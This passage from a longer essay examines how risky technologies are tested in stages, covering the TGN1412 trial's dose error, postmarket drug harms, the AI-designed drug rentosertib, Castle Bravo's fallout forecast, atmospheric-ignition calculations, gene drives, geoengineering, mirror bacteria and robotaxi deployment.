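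The hazard had been partly foreseen. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) describes how the trial was approved. A letter on TeGenero's notepaper told the ethics committee that the risk of harmful cytokine release was "considered to be low, although it cannot be completely excluded". The committee did not question the plan to dose eight people within two hours. The medical assessor at the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), did not question the intervals between doses or the choice of healthy volunteers. The volunteers' information sheet said that staff would stagger the doses "for practical reasons".

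### How the starting dose came out too high

After the trial, the MHRA concluded that the most likely cause was an effect in humans that "apparently adequate" animal testing had not predicted, as AnimalResearch.info's *Investigations into adverse incidents during clinical trials of TGN1412* records. The tests look less adequate beside the calculation of the dose, which Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, reconstructs for an industry taskforce:

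1. Monkeys showed no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg).
2. Adjusting for body surface area gave an equivalent human dose of 16 mg/kg.
3. The standard method divides this by a safety factor of at least 10, which gives 1.6 mg/kg.
4. TeGenero used a factor of 160 instead and arrived at 0.1 mg/kg, one five-hundredth of the dose that was harmless in monkeys.

This looks cautious, but every step starts from the monkeys. A different method starts from the way the drug works and estimates how many of the target receptors it will occupy:

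share occupied = C / (C + Kd)

C is the concentration of the drug in the blood, and Kd is the concentration at which it occupies half the receptors. For TGN1412, Kd was about 1.88 nanomolar. A 70 kg man given 0.1 mg/kg received 7 mg of antibody. In about 2.5 litres of blood plasma, that is a concentration of about 18.7 nanomolar. The share of receptors occupied was therefore 18.7/(18.7 + 1.88), or about 91%.

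| Dose (mg/kg) | Concentration (nanomolar) | CD28 receptors occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.187 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 1.87 | 50% |
| 0.1, the dose given | 18.7 | 91% |
| 1.6, the standard method's limit | 299 | 99% |

The first dose was already near the top of the curve, so the increases planned for later groups could have added little. Sims thinks 90% occupancy may be acceptable for a drug that blocks a receptor, since it only stops a signal, but that below 10% may be more suitable for a drug that switches cells on. That would mean a dose of about 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of what the men received. In cell experiments published in 2003, the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was derived made human T cells multiply at a concentration that corresponds to a similar dose, about 0.003 mg/kg, although nobody knew exactly how the two antibodies compared in strength.

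### Why the monkeys stayed well

Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe* reported that a government-appointed expert group found no evidence that anything other than the antibody's action on its intended target had caused the reaction. TGN1412 acted on human T cells as its designers intended, but far more strongly than they expected.

Stebbings and colleagues (2007), in *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412*, reproduced the reaction in the laboratory. Human white blood cells hardly responded to the antibody when it was dissolved in the liquid around them. When the researchers fixed it to a surface, the cells released large amounts of cytokines and multiplied, as they had in the volunteers. Monkey cells did not react this way.

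Eastwood and colleagues explained the difference in 2010. The storm probably came from effector memory cells, which are T cells that have met an infection before and can release cytokines very quickly. In humans, many of these cells carry CD28. In the macaques that TeGenero used, T cells lose CD28 as they become effector memory cells, so the antibody had nothing to bind to on them.

To check that monkeys were a suitable test animal, TeGenero confirmed that the antibody bound to their CD28, but it did not check the response that followed. A safety factor allows for humans being somewhat more sensitive than the test animal. It offers little protection if the animal lacks the reaction, because the harmless dose in the animal is then almost no guide to the harmless dose in humans. De Havilland made a similar mistake when it relied on a twenty-fold margin from a test section that early overloads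 had strengthened.

### Changes to first-in-human trials

The expert group published its final report in December 2006. For novel, potentially riskier drugs, it recommended giving the first dose to only one person and waiting long enough for a reaction to develop, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. It also suggested that patients might be better first subjects than healthy volunteers for drugs that affect the immune system. When choosing doses, companies should consider both the highest harmless dose in animals and the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect in humans, according to PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*. The second method gave a dose of 0.001 mg/kg for TGN1412.

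The Royal Statistical Society wanted each trial plan to justify the interval between dosing volunteers and state how long laboratory results would take. It said that trials with even a remote possibility of a cytokine storm should take place in a hospital with full specialist care. It also asked regulators to collect and share data on serious reactions in first trials, so that later applicants would have a better record of known hazards.

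The TGN1412 trial randomly gave salt water to one of the first four men and one of the last four, so there was a one in four chance that the first man would not receive the drug. Staff in such trials therefore have to wait after each early volunteer, or make sure that the first one gets the drug. A very low starting dose only postpones the danger, because the trial eventually has to reach doses that have an effect. For that stage, Sims suggests splitting a dose over three days, with 10% on the first, 30% on the second and 60% on the third, so that doctors can stop partway.

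The same antibody later returned to human trials under the name TAB08. BioCentury's *TGN1412* (2015) reported that a Russian company, TheraMAB, gave it to volunteers at far lower doses and completed an early trial in 2013 without adverse effects. The antibody was therefore not too dangerous to test in people. With a lower dose and a wait between volunteers, its first trial could probably have revealed the hazard without putting anyone in intensive care.

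### Harms that appear after approval

Many hazards get through all three phases. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) were withdrawn for safety reasons, given a new boxed warning (the most serious kind on a US drug label) or made the subject of an official safety announcement. The first of these events came a median of 4.2 years after approval, longer than most trials last.

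Only three of the 222 drugs left the market, and after most of the other safety events doctors could keep using the drug with more care, so a safety event does not mean that approval was a mistake. The count includes only harms that somebody noticed and reported, so the real number of late-appearing hazards is probably higher.

The FDA approves some cancer drugs early, on preliminary evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) found that 36 of the 52 (69%) approved this way from 2011 to 2020 later had a safety action, the first after a median of 2.2 years. This share is not comparable with Downing's 32% because it includes ordinary new label warnings, which 33 of the drugs received. At most 12 of the 52 (23%) had a boxed warning, safety announcement or withdrawal.

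Approved monoclonal antibodies received new boxed warnings at a rate of 3.4% a year, according to *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies*. In 14 of the 19 cases, the label already carried a milder warning about the same harm, and doctors learned from wider use that it was more serious than they had thought.

Closer monitoring of new users does not always uncover much. South Korea requires companies to study patients after a drug goes on sale. *Analysis of Mandatory Post-Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* (2026) reviewed 24 of these studies and found that their safety results mostly matched what was already known. This is roughly what we would expect from the rule of three, since following another few thousand patients is unlikely to reveal harms much rarer than those phase 3 could detect.

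### Rentosertib, a drug designed with AI

Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but do not reverse it. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), which developed the drug, one AI system identified the enzyme TNIK as a promising target, and another designed molecules to block it. Both the target and the molecule were new, so researchers had little earlier experience to guide their search for side effects.

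The design work was quick. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a molecule for further testing. Insilico says its projects reach that point in 12 to 18 months on average, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for traditional methods, and that its chemists make and test only 60 to 200 molecules per project. These are the company's own figures, and they imply a saving of at least a year.

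After a phase 1 trial with 78 healthy participants, Insilico tested the drug in 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Each patient took a randomly assigned treatment for 12 weeks: a placebo, 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which treatment, and patients could stay on their existing medicines.

The trial's main purpose was to check safety, and Xu and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Between 72% and 83% of patients in each rentosertib group had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo. These differences could easily be chance, because in a group of 18, three more patients with an adverse event raise the rate by 17 percentage points. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment, and *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*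 (2026) also lists low potassium.

The trial also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs in one breath. The average rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. This is encouraging because lung function normally declines in this disease. But the 95% confidence intervals overlapped (11 to 186 millilitres for the drug and −116 to 76 for the placebo), and the trial was too small to settle whether the drug works.

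The trial was also too small to rule out fairly common harms. Only 54 patients took rentosertib, so a side effect that strikes one patient in 100 would have had a 58% chance of not appearing. Twelve weeks is also too short to learn much about the effects of years of treatment.

Insilico Medicine skipped the larger phase 2b trial that often comes next and went directly to phase 3 in China, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported. On 9 September 2026 the company announced that the first patient had received a dose. It plans to enrol 320 patients for 52 weeks. If half of them take the drug, the chance of missing a one-in-100 side effect falls to 20%, but the chance of missing a one-in-1,000 side effect is still 85%.

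AI shortened the search for a target and a molecule, but not the human trials. Insilico gave the drug to its first volunteers in late 2021, so by the start of phase 3 the human trials had already taken nearly five years, about three times as long as the design work. Trials have to track the scarring of patients' lungs, which happens at the same speed however the drug was designed. *AI Meets IPF* (2025), written by the drug's developers, says that their advances do not matter unless the drugs prove safe and effective in trials. Faster design also increases the number of drugs waiting to be tested. Insilico has chosen 31 molecules for further development, of which 13 have clearance for human trials.

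### Proposals to shorten testing

In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to make animal tests the exception within three to five years, starting with monoclonal antibodies. Companies would instead use computer models of toxicity, including AI models, and tests on human cells and miniature lab-grown organs. In December 2025 the agency issued draft guidance that would cut back long monkey studies for many antibodies.

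TGN1412 gives supporters a good example, because tests on monkeys wrongly suggested that the drug was safe and a test on human cells later revealed the danger. Opponents can point out that Stebbings and colleagues developed their test after the disaster, when they knew what reaction to look for, and that human cells had hardly reacted in the more obvious test, with the antibody dissolved. Computer models have a similar weakness, because they learn from drugs whose harms are already recorded. They are likely to work best on molecules that resemble older ones and worst on those with a new mechanism. Tests on cells in a dish also miss harms that involve several organs, such as when the liver turns a harmless drug into one that damages the heart.

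Another proposal would reduce the usual number of phase 3 trials. In February 2026 two FDA leaders, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, announced that the default for approval would become one main trial plus supporting evidence, instead of two main trials. Supporters argue that researchers now understand better how drugs work, so a second trial often adds cost and delay without providing much information. Someone with a disease like pulmonary fibrosis may die during a two-year delay.

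The statistical objection is that, by the usual standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial, but only a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two independent ones. A single trial with a stricter threshold can match the lower chance, though it cannot protect against a mistake in how that trial was run. Safety depends more on the number of patients than on the number of trials. If companies drop one of two trials of equal size, half as many people take the drug before approval, and the limit from the rule of three doubles. One trial as large as the two combined would avoid this, but would save less money.

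Past experience gives only a weak warning about faster approval. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) cites a finding that drugs approved through accelerated routes are 3.5 times as likely to receive a boxed warning later. Regulators mostly use those routes for serious diseases, where they accept more toxic drugs, so the shorter trials may explain only part of the difference.

The case for replacing animal tests would be stronger if companies ran the new tests alongside the old ones for several years and recorded each prediction before the first volunteer took the drug. Regulators could then count how often each method was right. This would delay the savings, since companies would pay for both kinds of test in the meantime.

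## Trials that are dangerous or irreversible: Castle Bravo and gene drives

The first trial of TGN1412 could have revealed the hazard much more safely. Some technologies cannot be tested so safely. A hydrogen bomb does its harm during the test itself, and a gene that spreads on its own may not stay where researchers release it.

### A bomb larger than its forecast

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States set off a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons), more than any other American test. Its planners had expected 6 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours, exposing about 665 islanders to excessive radiation.

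Lithium-7, the more common form of lithium in nature, contributed little to Castle Bravo's high yield, according to modern simulations at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The Livermore laboratory got similar results with its own codes. The usual explanation for the yield is that the designers treated lithium-7 as nearly inert, when it actually added a great deal to the explosion. Bates and Chadwick (2024), who work at Los Alamos, call this explanation false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. It is plausible because physicists' estimates of how readily lithium-7 reacts with fast neutrons rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954.

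The test showed that the forecast was wrong, but the real cause is still unclear seventy years later. Bates and Chadwick can only speculate about it, and think nobody may ever fully understand it. Outsiders can't easily check their conclusion, since the details of the miscalculation were still classified in 2014.

### Why the fallout forecast failed

The size of the explosion explains less of the harm than it seems to. In *Castle Bravo*, a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) found that the designers had warned the test's scientific leaders two weeks beforehand that the yield could be this large. The designers called this yield an upper limit "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". Even at the expected yield, fallout would have reached Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 110 miles away. A later 7-megaton test produced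 a cloud 45 miles wide within ten minutes, compared with 75 miles for Bravo.

The important high-altitude winds were within about 10 degrees of the forecast, which is a normal error. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission was therefore wrong when he told reporters that month that the wind had shifted unexpectedly.

The forecasters' main mistake was to model Bravo's fallout as coming from a column 15 miles wide that ended at the base of the stratosphere. After a 10.4-megaton test in 1952, search teams could account for only about 5% of the radioactive debris. One theory was that the rest had risen into the stratosphere and stayed there while its radioactivity faded. The forecasters did not fully trust this theory, but they still based their model on it and then added safety margins.

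| Assumption | Earlier practice | Bravo forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of significant fallout | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Smallest particle included | 0.1 mm | 0.07 mm |
| Allowance for sideways spread | 10° on each side | 15° on each side |

These changes enlarged the danger area around the column, but none allowed for fallout from a source other than the column. The explosion pulverised about ten million tons of coral and carried much of it into the stratosphere, where the cloud spread to a width of about 100 miles. Radioactive material coated the coral grains, and the larger grains fell quickly. At the assumed speed of 5,000 feet an hour, debris from the base of the stratosphere would have taken more than 12 hours to reach the ground, but potentially lethal fallout began to land on the northern islands of Rongelap Atoll within five hours.

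Before Bravo, naval scientists predicted its fallout by scaling up the pattern from a 1.1-kiloton explosion in Nevada. Their prediction put the inhabited atolls well outside the dangerous area. Bravo was nearly 14,000 times as powerful as the Nevada explosion. The cloud from a 1.1-kiloton explosion does not reach the stratosphere, so the Nevada test could not reveal this hazard, just as T2's one-litre reactor could not reveal the second reaction.

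The one hint came in July 1953, when Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft sampling the 1952 cloud, reported possible fallout from its upper part. Planners considered this mainly an academic question, because they expected such particles to fall too slowly to be dangerous.

The need for good data also made the test more dangerous. Four of the six explosions in the series took place on barges, partly to reduce local fallout. But Bravo needed so many instruments that its scientists put it on a reef, and the explosion turned the reef's coral into fallout.

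Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the defence agency, so both had some reason to defend the people who ran the test. But their account of the fallout has good independent support. After Bravo, oceanographers quickly arranged to sample seawater across a wide area and used the samples to map fallout from a 13.5-megaton test in May. The pattern fitted a model in which about 90% of the fallout came from the stratosphere.

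### Rongelap and the Lucky Dragon

Nobody had told the islanders what to do about fallout. On Rongelap a local health practitioner, Jabwe, closed the wells and told people not to drink the water. A US destroyer and a seaplane evacuated the 64 people there on 3 March, two days after the explosion, and the destroyer picked up another 18 who were fishing at a neighbouring atoll. The estimated doses were about 130 roentgens on Rongelap and 80 for the fishing party, compared with a limit of 3.9 for the test's staff. Many of the evacuees developed skin burns, hair loss and changes in their blood.

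About 400 people lived on Ailuk, an atoll further along the fallout's path. Commanders expected them to receive a lifetime dose of somewhat under 20 roentgens and did not evacuate them, although two ships were available.

The Rongelap community returned home in 1957 and left again in 1985 because of lasting contamination. The National Security Archive cites an estimate by the US National Cancer Institute that fallout may account for 55% of all cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and the neighbouring atoll.

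The fallout also landed on the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23. It was about 85 miles from the explosion, outside the official danger area, and aircraft searching the region by radar had missed it. Its radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Some of the test's medical staff blamed his death less on the radiation than on his treatment, which included at least 73 transfusions of blood and plasma, but he needed that treatment because of the fallout.

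The United States enlarged the danger area tenfold, to 570,000 square miles, and paid Japan $2 million in compensation. Public anger over Bravo helped start the campaign that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The test was informative because it disproved a theory about fallout within hours. But the people who suffered most of the harm had not agreed to take part, and a wider evacuation beforehand would have protected the islanders even though the forecast was wrong.

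### Could a nuclear explosion ignite the atmosphere?

Bravo's planners could at least learn from it and change later tests. Physicists working on the first atomic bomb had considered a failure that nobody would have survived to learn from. They asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to make the surrounding air fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

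No experiment could safely settle whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the case against ignition in a secret Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. Physicists had judged the danger negligible before that test, but it is unclear how closely their reasoning matched the report's.

The three physicists compared the energy that hot air gains from fusion with the energy it loses. To be safe, they overestimated the gains. They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei would react every time they touched, although most such collisions probably do nothing. They also assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most energetic result they thought worth considering, and that all of this energy heated the nearby air.

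A very hot gas loses energy mainly through its electrons, which give off X-rays and other radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to most of this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer. Physicists already understood this process well and could calculate its rate with some confidence.

Even with the exaggerated gains, the losses were larger at every temperature. The smallest ratio of losses to gains was about 1.6, at a temperature just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees). That is a narrow margin, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to such a temperature. Particles from the reactions would travel about 57 metres before losing their energy, so most of them would escape from a small fireball. In a much larger fireball, radiation would collide with electrons on its way out and carry off even more of their energy, widening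 the margin.

A larger region of hot air does not hold on to its energy better, as a larger reactor did at T2, because hot air loses radiation from its whole volume and not just through its surface.

The report still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and rested on little experimental data. In 1979, two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a more complete analysis, which concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could burn in this way under any circumstances. They found a much more reassuring margin than a ratio of 1.6. The oceans could burn only if they contained about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb released 20 million megatons.

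### The chance that the argument is wrong

When a safety case depends on calculation alone, its own reliability becomes part of the risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to take this into account. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

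P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

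A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many papers with serious errors are never retracted, so the rate of flaws is probably higher, although it may be lower in physics than in medicine.

An argument can fail in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in the calculations. If these have a 99.9%, 99% and 99.9% chance of being sound, the whole argument has a 98.8% chance. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. The Bravo fallout forecast failed in its model. The forecasters predicted the important winds fairly well but assumed the wrong shape for the cloud. A safety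 margin calculated within a model gives little protection when the model is wrong.

For ordinary risks, an unknown flaw in the argument is as likely to mean that the risk is lower than reported as that it is higher. But when the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, and it could be much higher. Although any argument might be flawed, Ord and colleagues argue that a safety case can still succeed, because a second, independent argument shrinks the problem. If each of two arguments has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. But two calculations often share a theory, just as two versions of a program can share a mistake. The 1946 and 1979 analyses both relied on standard nuclear physics, so they were only partly independent.

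A harder problem is that nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. In the example, lowering that guess from one in a thousand to one in a million cuts the total risk from about one in a million to about two in a billion. The formula is therefore better for identifying unjustifiably low risk estimates than for replacing them.

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. But even if the chance of a flaw in the argument behind that estimate were one in a trillion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a trillion, the total would be 10⁻²⁴, which is 10¹⁶ times larger. Cosmic rays provided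 better evidence, because they have struck the Earth and other bodies at comparable or higher energies for billions of years. These collisions were in effect a natural trial, although physicists still had to show that they were similar enough to those in the collider.

### Gene drives

A gene normally has a 50% chance of passing from a parent to each of its offspring. A gene drive raises that chance, in some designs to above 90%, as GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026) explains. Usually, the drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so a parent with one copy passes it on as if it had two. Researchers hope to use drives against malaria, either by spreading a gene that stops mosquitoes from carrying the parasite or by reducing their numbers.

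If p is the share of gene copies in a population that carry a drive with 90% inheritance, and the drive does its carriers no harm, the share in the next generation is

p′ = p × [1 + 0.8 × (1 − p)]

The table starts with the drive on 0.1% of gene copies. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about that frequency.

| Generation | Share of gene copies with the drive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
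| 4 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 10% |
| 12 | 66% |
| 16 | 99.7% |

Malaria mosquitoes can produce a new generation in a few weeks, so 16 generations may take only a year or two.

A drive can spread even if it harms its carriers. Suppose it makes them 10% less successful at breeding. In a stable population, an animal leaves two offspring on average, so each carrier of a rare drive leaves 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62 carriers. If the actual number varies randomly around this average (a Poisson distribution), the chance q that one carrier's line eventually dies out satisfies

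q = exp[−1.62 × (1 − q)]

which gives about 35%. The chance that the lines of ten carriers all die out is about 1 in 40,000. Real mosquitoes vary more in how many offspring they leave, so more lines would fail, but a handful of escaped insects could still be enough.

Charleston Noble, Ben Adlam and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive in wild populations* (2018). Their model included resistance, which arises when a mutation stops the drive from copying itself. Many scientists had expected resistance to keep an accidental release small. In the model, even fairly inefficient drives usually spread widely before resistance stopped them, and very little migration was enough to carry them into neighbouring populations. The model leaves out much of real ecology, but it is reason enough not to assume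 that a small release will stay small.

Gene drives pose a serious difficulty for staged deployment. *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), a report by the US National Academies, recommended moving from preparation and laboratory work to field research, then to staged releases into the environment and monitoring afterwards, with each step taken only when the evidence supported it. The Academies found too little evidence to justify releasing a drive at that time, but supported laboratory research and carefully controlled field trials. This approach works well up to the first open release. After that, a drive designed to spread can reach new areas even if researchers have decided against a wider release.

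### Drives that stop by themselves

Some researchers have responded by designing drives that cannot spread indefinitely. A split drive keeps its two essential parts at different places in the genome. One part is inherited normally, so it becomes rarer if it harms its carriers, and the other part can't copy itself without the first. A daisy-chain drive has several parts, each of which helps the next one spread. Nothing helps the first part spread, so it gradually disappears, then the second does, and eventually the drive stops. Other designs spread only if carriers make up more than a certain share of the population. A few migrants are therefore unlikely to establish the drive elsewhere, and people could remove it by releasing enough ordinary insects.

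These designs make a field trial much safer but somewhat less representative. A trial of a drive that fades after ten generations will not show what happens after a hundred, when resistance may have evolved or predators may have changed their diet. A mutation or unexpected recombination could also turn a self-limiting drive into one that keeps spreading, so researchers would have to check for this in very large laboratory populations before the trial.

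Field work so far has used insects without a gene drive. Djibouti began releasing genetically modified mosquitoes in 2024, and LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* announces research there that should inform larger studies. In August 2025 the research group Target Malaria released genetically modified male mosquitoes in a village in Burkina Faso, but the government halted the project later that month. Scientists in Tanzania have built a gene-drive mosquito, but only for work in containment.

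In November 2026, SciDev.Net's explainer *Malaria control* still treated control over the technology's risks, rules and use in Africa as an open question. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* argues that countries need evidence to weigh the benefits against the risks. Trials of mosquitoes without a gene drive can supply some of this evidence, such as how far released males fly and whether wild females mate with them. These trials cannot show how a self-sustaining drive would change an ecosystem, so governments will probably have to decide whether to allow one before anyone has direct evidence of its effects.

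### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by putting fine droplets into the stratosphere. Alan Robock and colleagues argued in *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010) that nobody can fully test this without deploying it. A small experiment could check how the first droplets form, but droplets grow differently when new material enters an existing cloud, and testing that would require a cloud that would spread around the world. Researchers would also need a large effect lasting about a decade to separate the climate's response from natural variation.

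A simple calculation supports the last point. Suppose global temperature varies randomly by about 0.1 °C from year to year, and researchers compare equal periods with and without the droplets. To detect a cooling of ΔT at two standard errors, each period must last about

n = 8 × (0.1/ΔT)² years

A cooling of 0.5 °C would be detectable within a year, but a cautious test of 0.05 °C would need about 32 years in each period. Effects on harvests, which are among those people most need to know about, would take even longer to detect because regional rainfall varies more than global temperature.

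Douglas MacMynowski and colleagues replied in *Can we test geoengineering?* (2011) that researchers could vary the amount of reflected sunlight on a fixed schedule and look for changes with the same rhythm. This would allow a smaller test, but it would still take years and reveal little about slow or regional effects. Volcanic eruptions also provide evidence, such as Mount Pinatubo's in 1991, which cooled the Earth by about half a degree, but a single pulse that fades within two or three years differs from decades of continuous injection.

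Robock's claim is therefore right about the full climate response, but it does not justify rejecting every small experiment. Measuring how droplets form and affect ozone would improve the models without noticeably changing the climate. Opponents worry more that such experiments would make deployment politically easier, and that objection applies however well the tests work. Harvard researchers cancelled a small balloon experiment in 2024 after years of opposition.

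### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right hand. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can make yet, would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape many of the defences that protect people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise molecules partly by their shape. They also warned that natural predators might not control it. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to support work aimed at creating them.

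Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. There is still disagreement about which earlier steps to restrict, because individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce and may make useful medicines. It is also uncertain whether a mirror bacterium would find enough food to spread widely. Releasing one would settle the question but could cause irreversible harm, and even a contained experiment would require creating the organism first. Researchers can instead study how immune cells respond to isolated mirror molecules, which is less conclusive but far safer.

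### What can replace the field trial

Calculations are most reliable when they only have to show that one quantity is larger than another. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could assume the worst about how nitrogen nuclei react and still find that energy losses exceeded gains. The Bravo forecasters had to predict where debris would land, so one wrong assumption about the cloud could make the forecast wrong. Forecasts of how an ecosystem will respond to a gene drive are more like the Bravo forecast, but with many more unknowns.

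Containment lets researchers observe the real organism and repeat the experiment after a failure. But a caged population has no migrating neighbours and few natural predators. The risk of escape also grows as more laboratories do the work. If each laboratory had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape each year, the chance of at least one escape from 30 laboratories over ten years would be about 26%. Combining physical barriers with a split drive, or working where the species cannot survive outdoors, would lower that risk considerably. Even a much smaller chance may be too high for an organism that might spread worldwide after one escape.

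Reversible variants give the best evidence about real conditions, as long as the reversal has been shown to work. They seem the most promising way forward for gene drives. Researchers could learn a good deal from a local, self-limiting release before anyone decides on a permanent one, although that decision would still depend partly on models.

Abstaining from a technology gives the strongest protection, but only while everyone abstains, and it produces no experience of the technology in use. The benefits lost also vary widely. Without mirror bacteria we would lose little, because most of the expected benefits come from mirror molecules that chemists can make without them. Without gene drives we could lose far more, since GeneBites suggests they could save hundreds of thousands of lives a year. That figure assumes the drives work, but malaria will keep killing people while researchers look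 for a safe way to test whether they do.

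## Robotaxis: widening service city by city

Robotaxis are well suited to staged deployment because their operator can take them off the road overnight, which nobody can do with a gene drive, and because most faults show up as single incidents while there is still time to correct them. However, the trials take place on public streets, among people who haven't agreed to take part.

### How a service widens

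Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest American robotaxi service. It opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020 and later added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By November 2026 it operated in 15 cities, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Employees began riding in driverless cars on Phoenix freeways in January 2024, nearly two years before the public could.

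The stages usually come in this order, though they overlap, and companies repeat some of them for each new city or type of weather.

| Stage | Who is exposed | What the company records |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nobody | Simulated collisions and near misses |
| Closed course | Test staff | Responses to staged situations |
| Public roads with a safety driver | The driver and other road users | Miles, and each time the driver takes over |
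| No driver, employees as passengers | Employees and other road users | Crashes, hard braking, requests for remote help |
| Public service in a limited area | Passengers and other road users | The same, plus complaints and crash reports to regulators |
| More cities, freeways, rain and snow | Many more of both | Crash rates for each area, compared with human drivers |

California makes companies report takeovers by safety drivers every year, but these are an imperfect measure of progress because the number can fall when routes get easier or drivers become more relaxed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that the trend is useful for planning but should not be used to support a claim of safety.

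Crashes are rare, so engineers also learn from individual decisions by the car's software. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that checks the main driving software and can intervene, for instance by braking. If the monitor lets the car continue, later events show whether that was right. If it brakes and no crash follows, engineers have to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done to judge whether the braking was necessary.

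### How many miles would show safety

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated, in *Driving to Safety*, how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it was no more deadly than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. By the rule of three, the number of miles without a death needed to show this with 95% confidence is

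n ≈ 3/p = 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover this distance. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Showing a modest improvement takes much longer if the fleet does have some deaths. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and a fleet 20% safer would have about 43, which is roughly the smallest difference that could not easily be due to chance. The same hundred cars would need more than 220 years to drive 5 billion miles.

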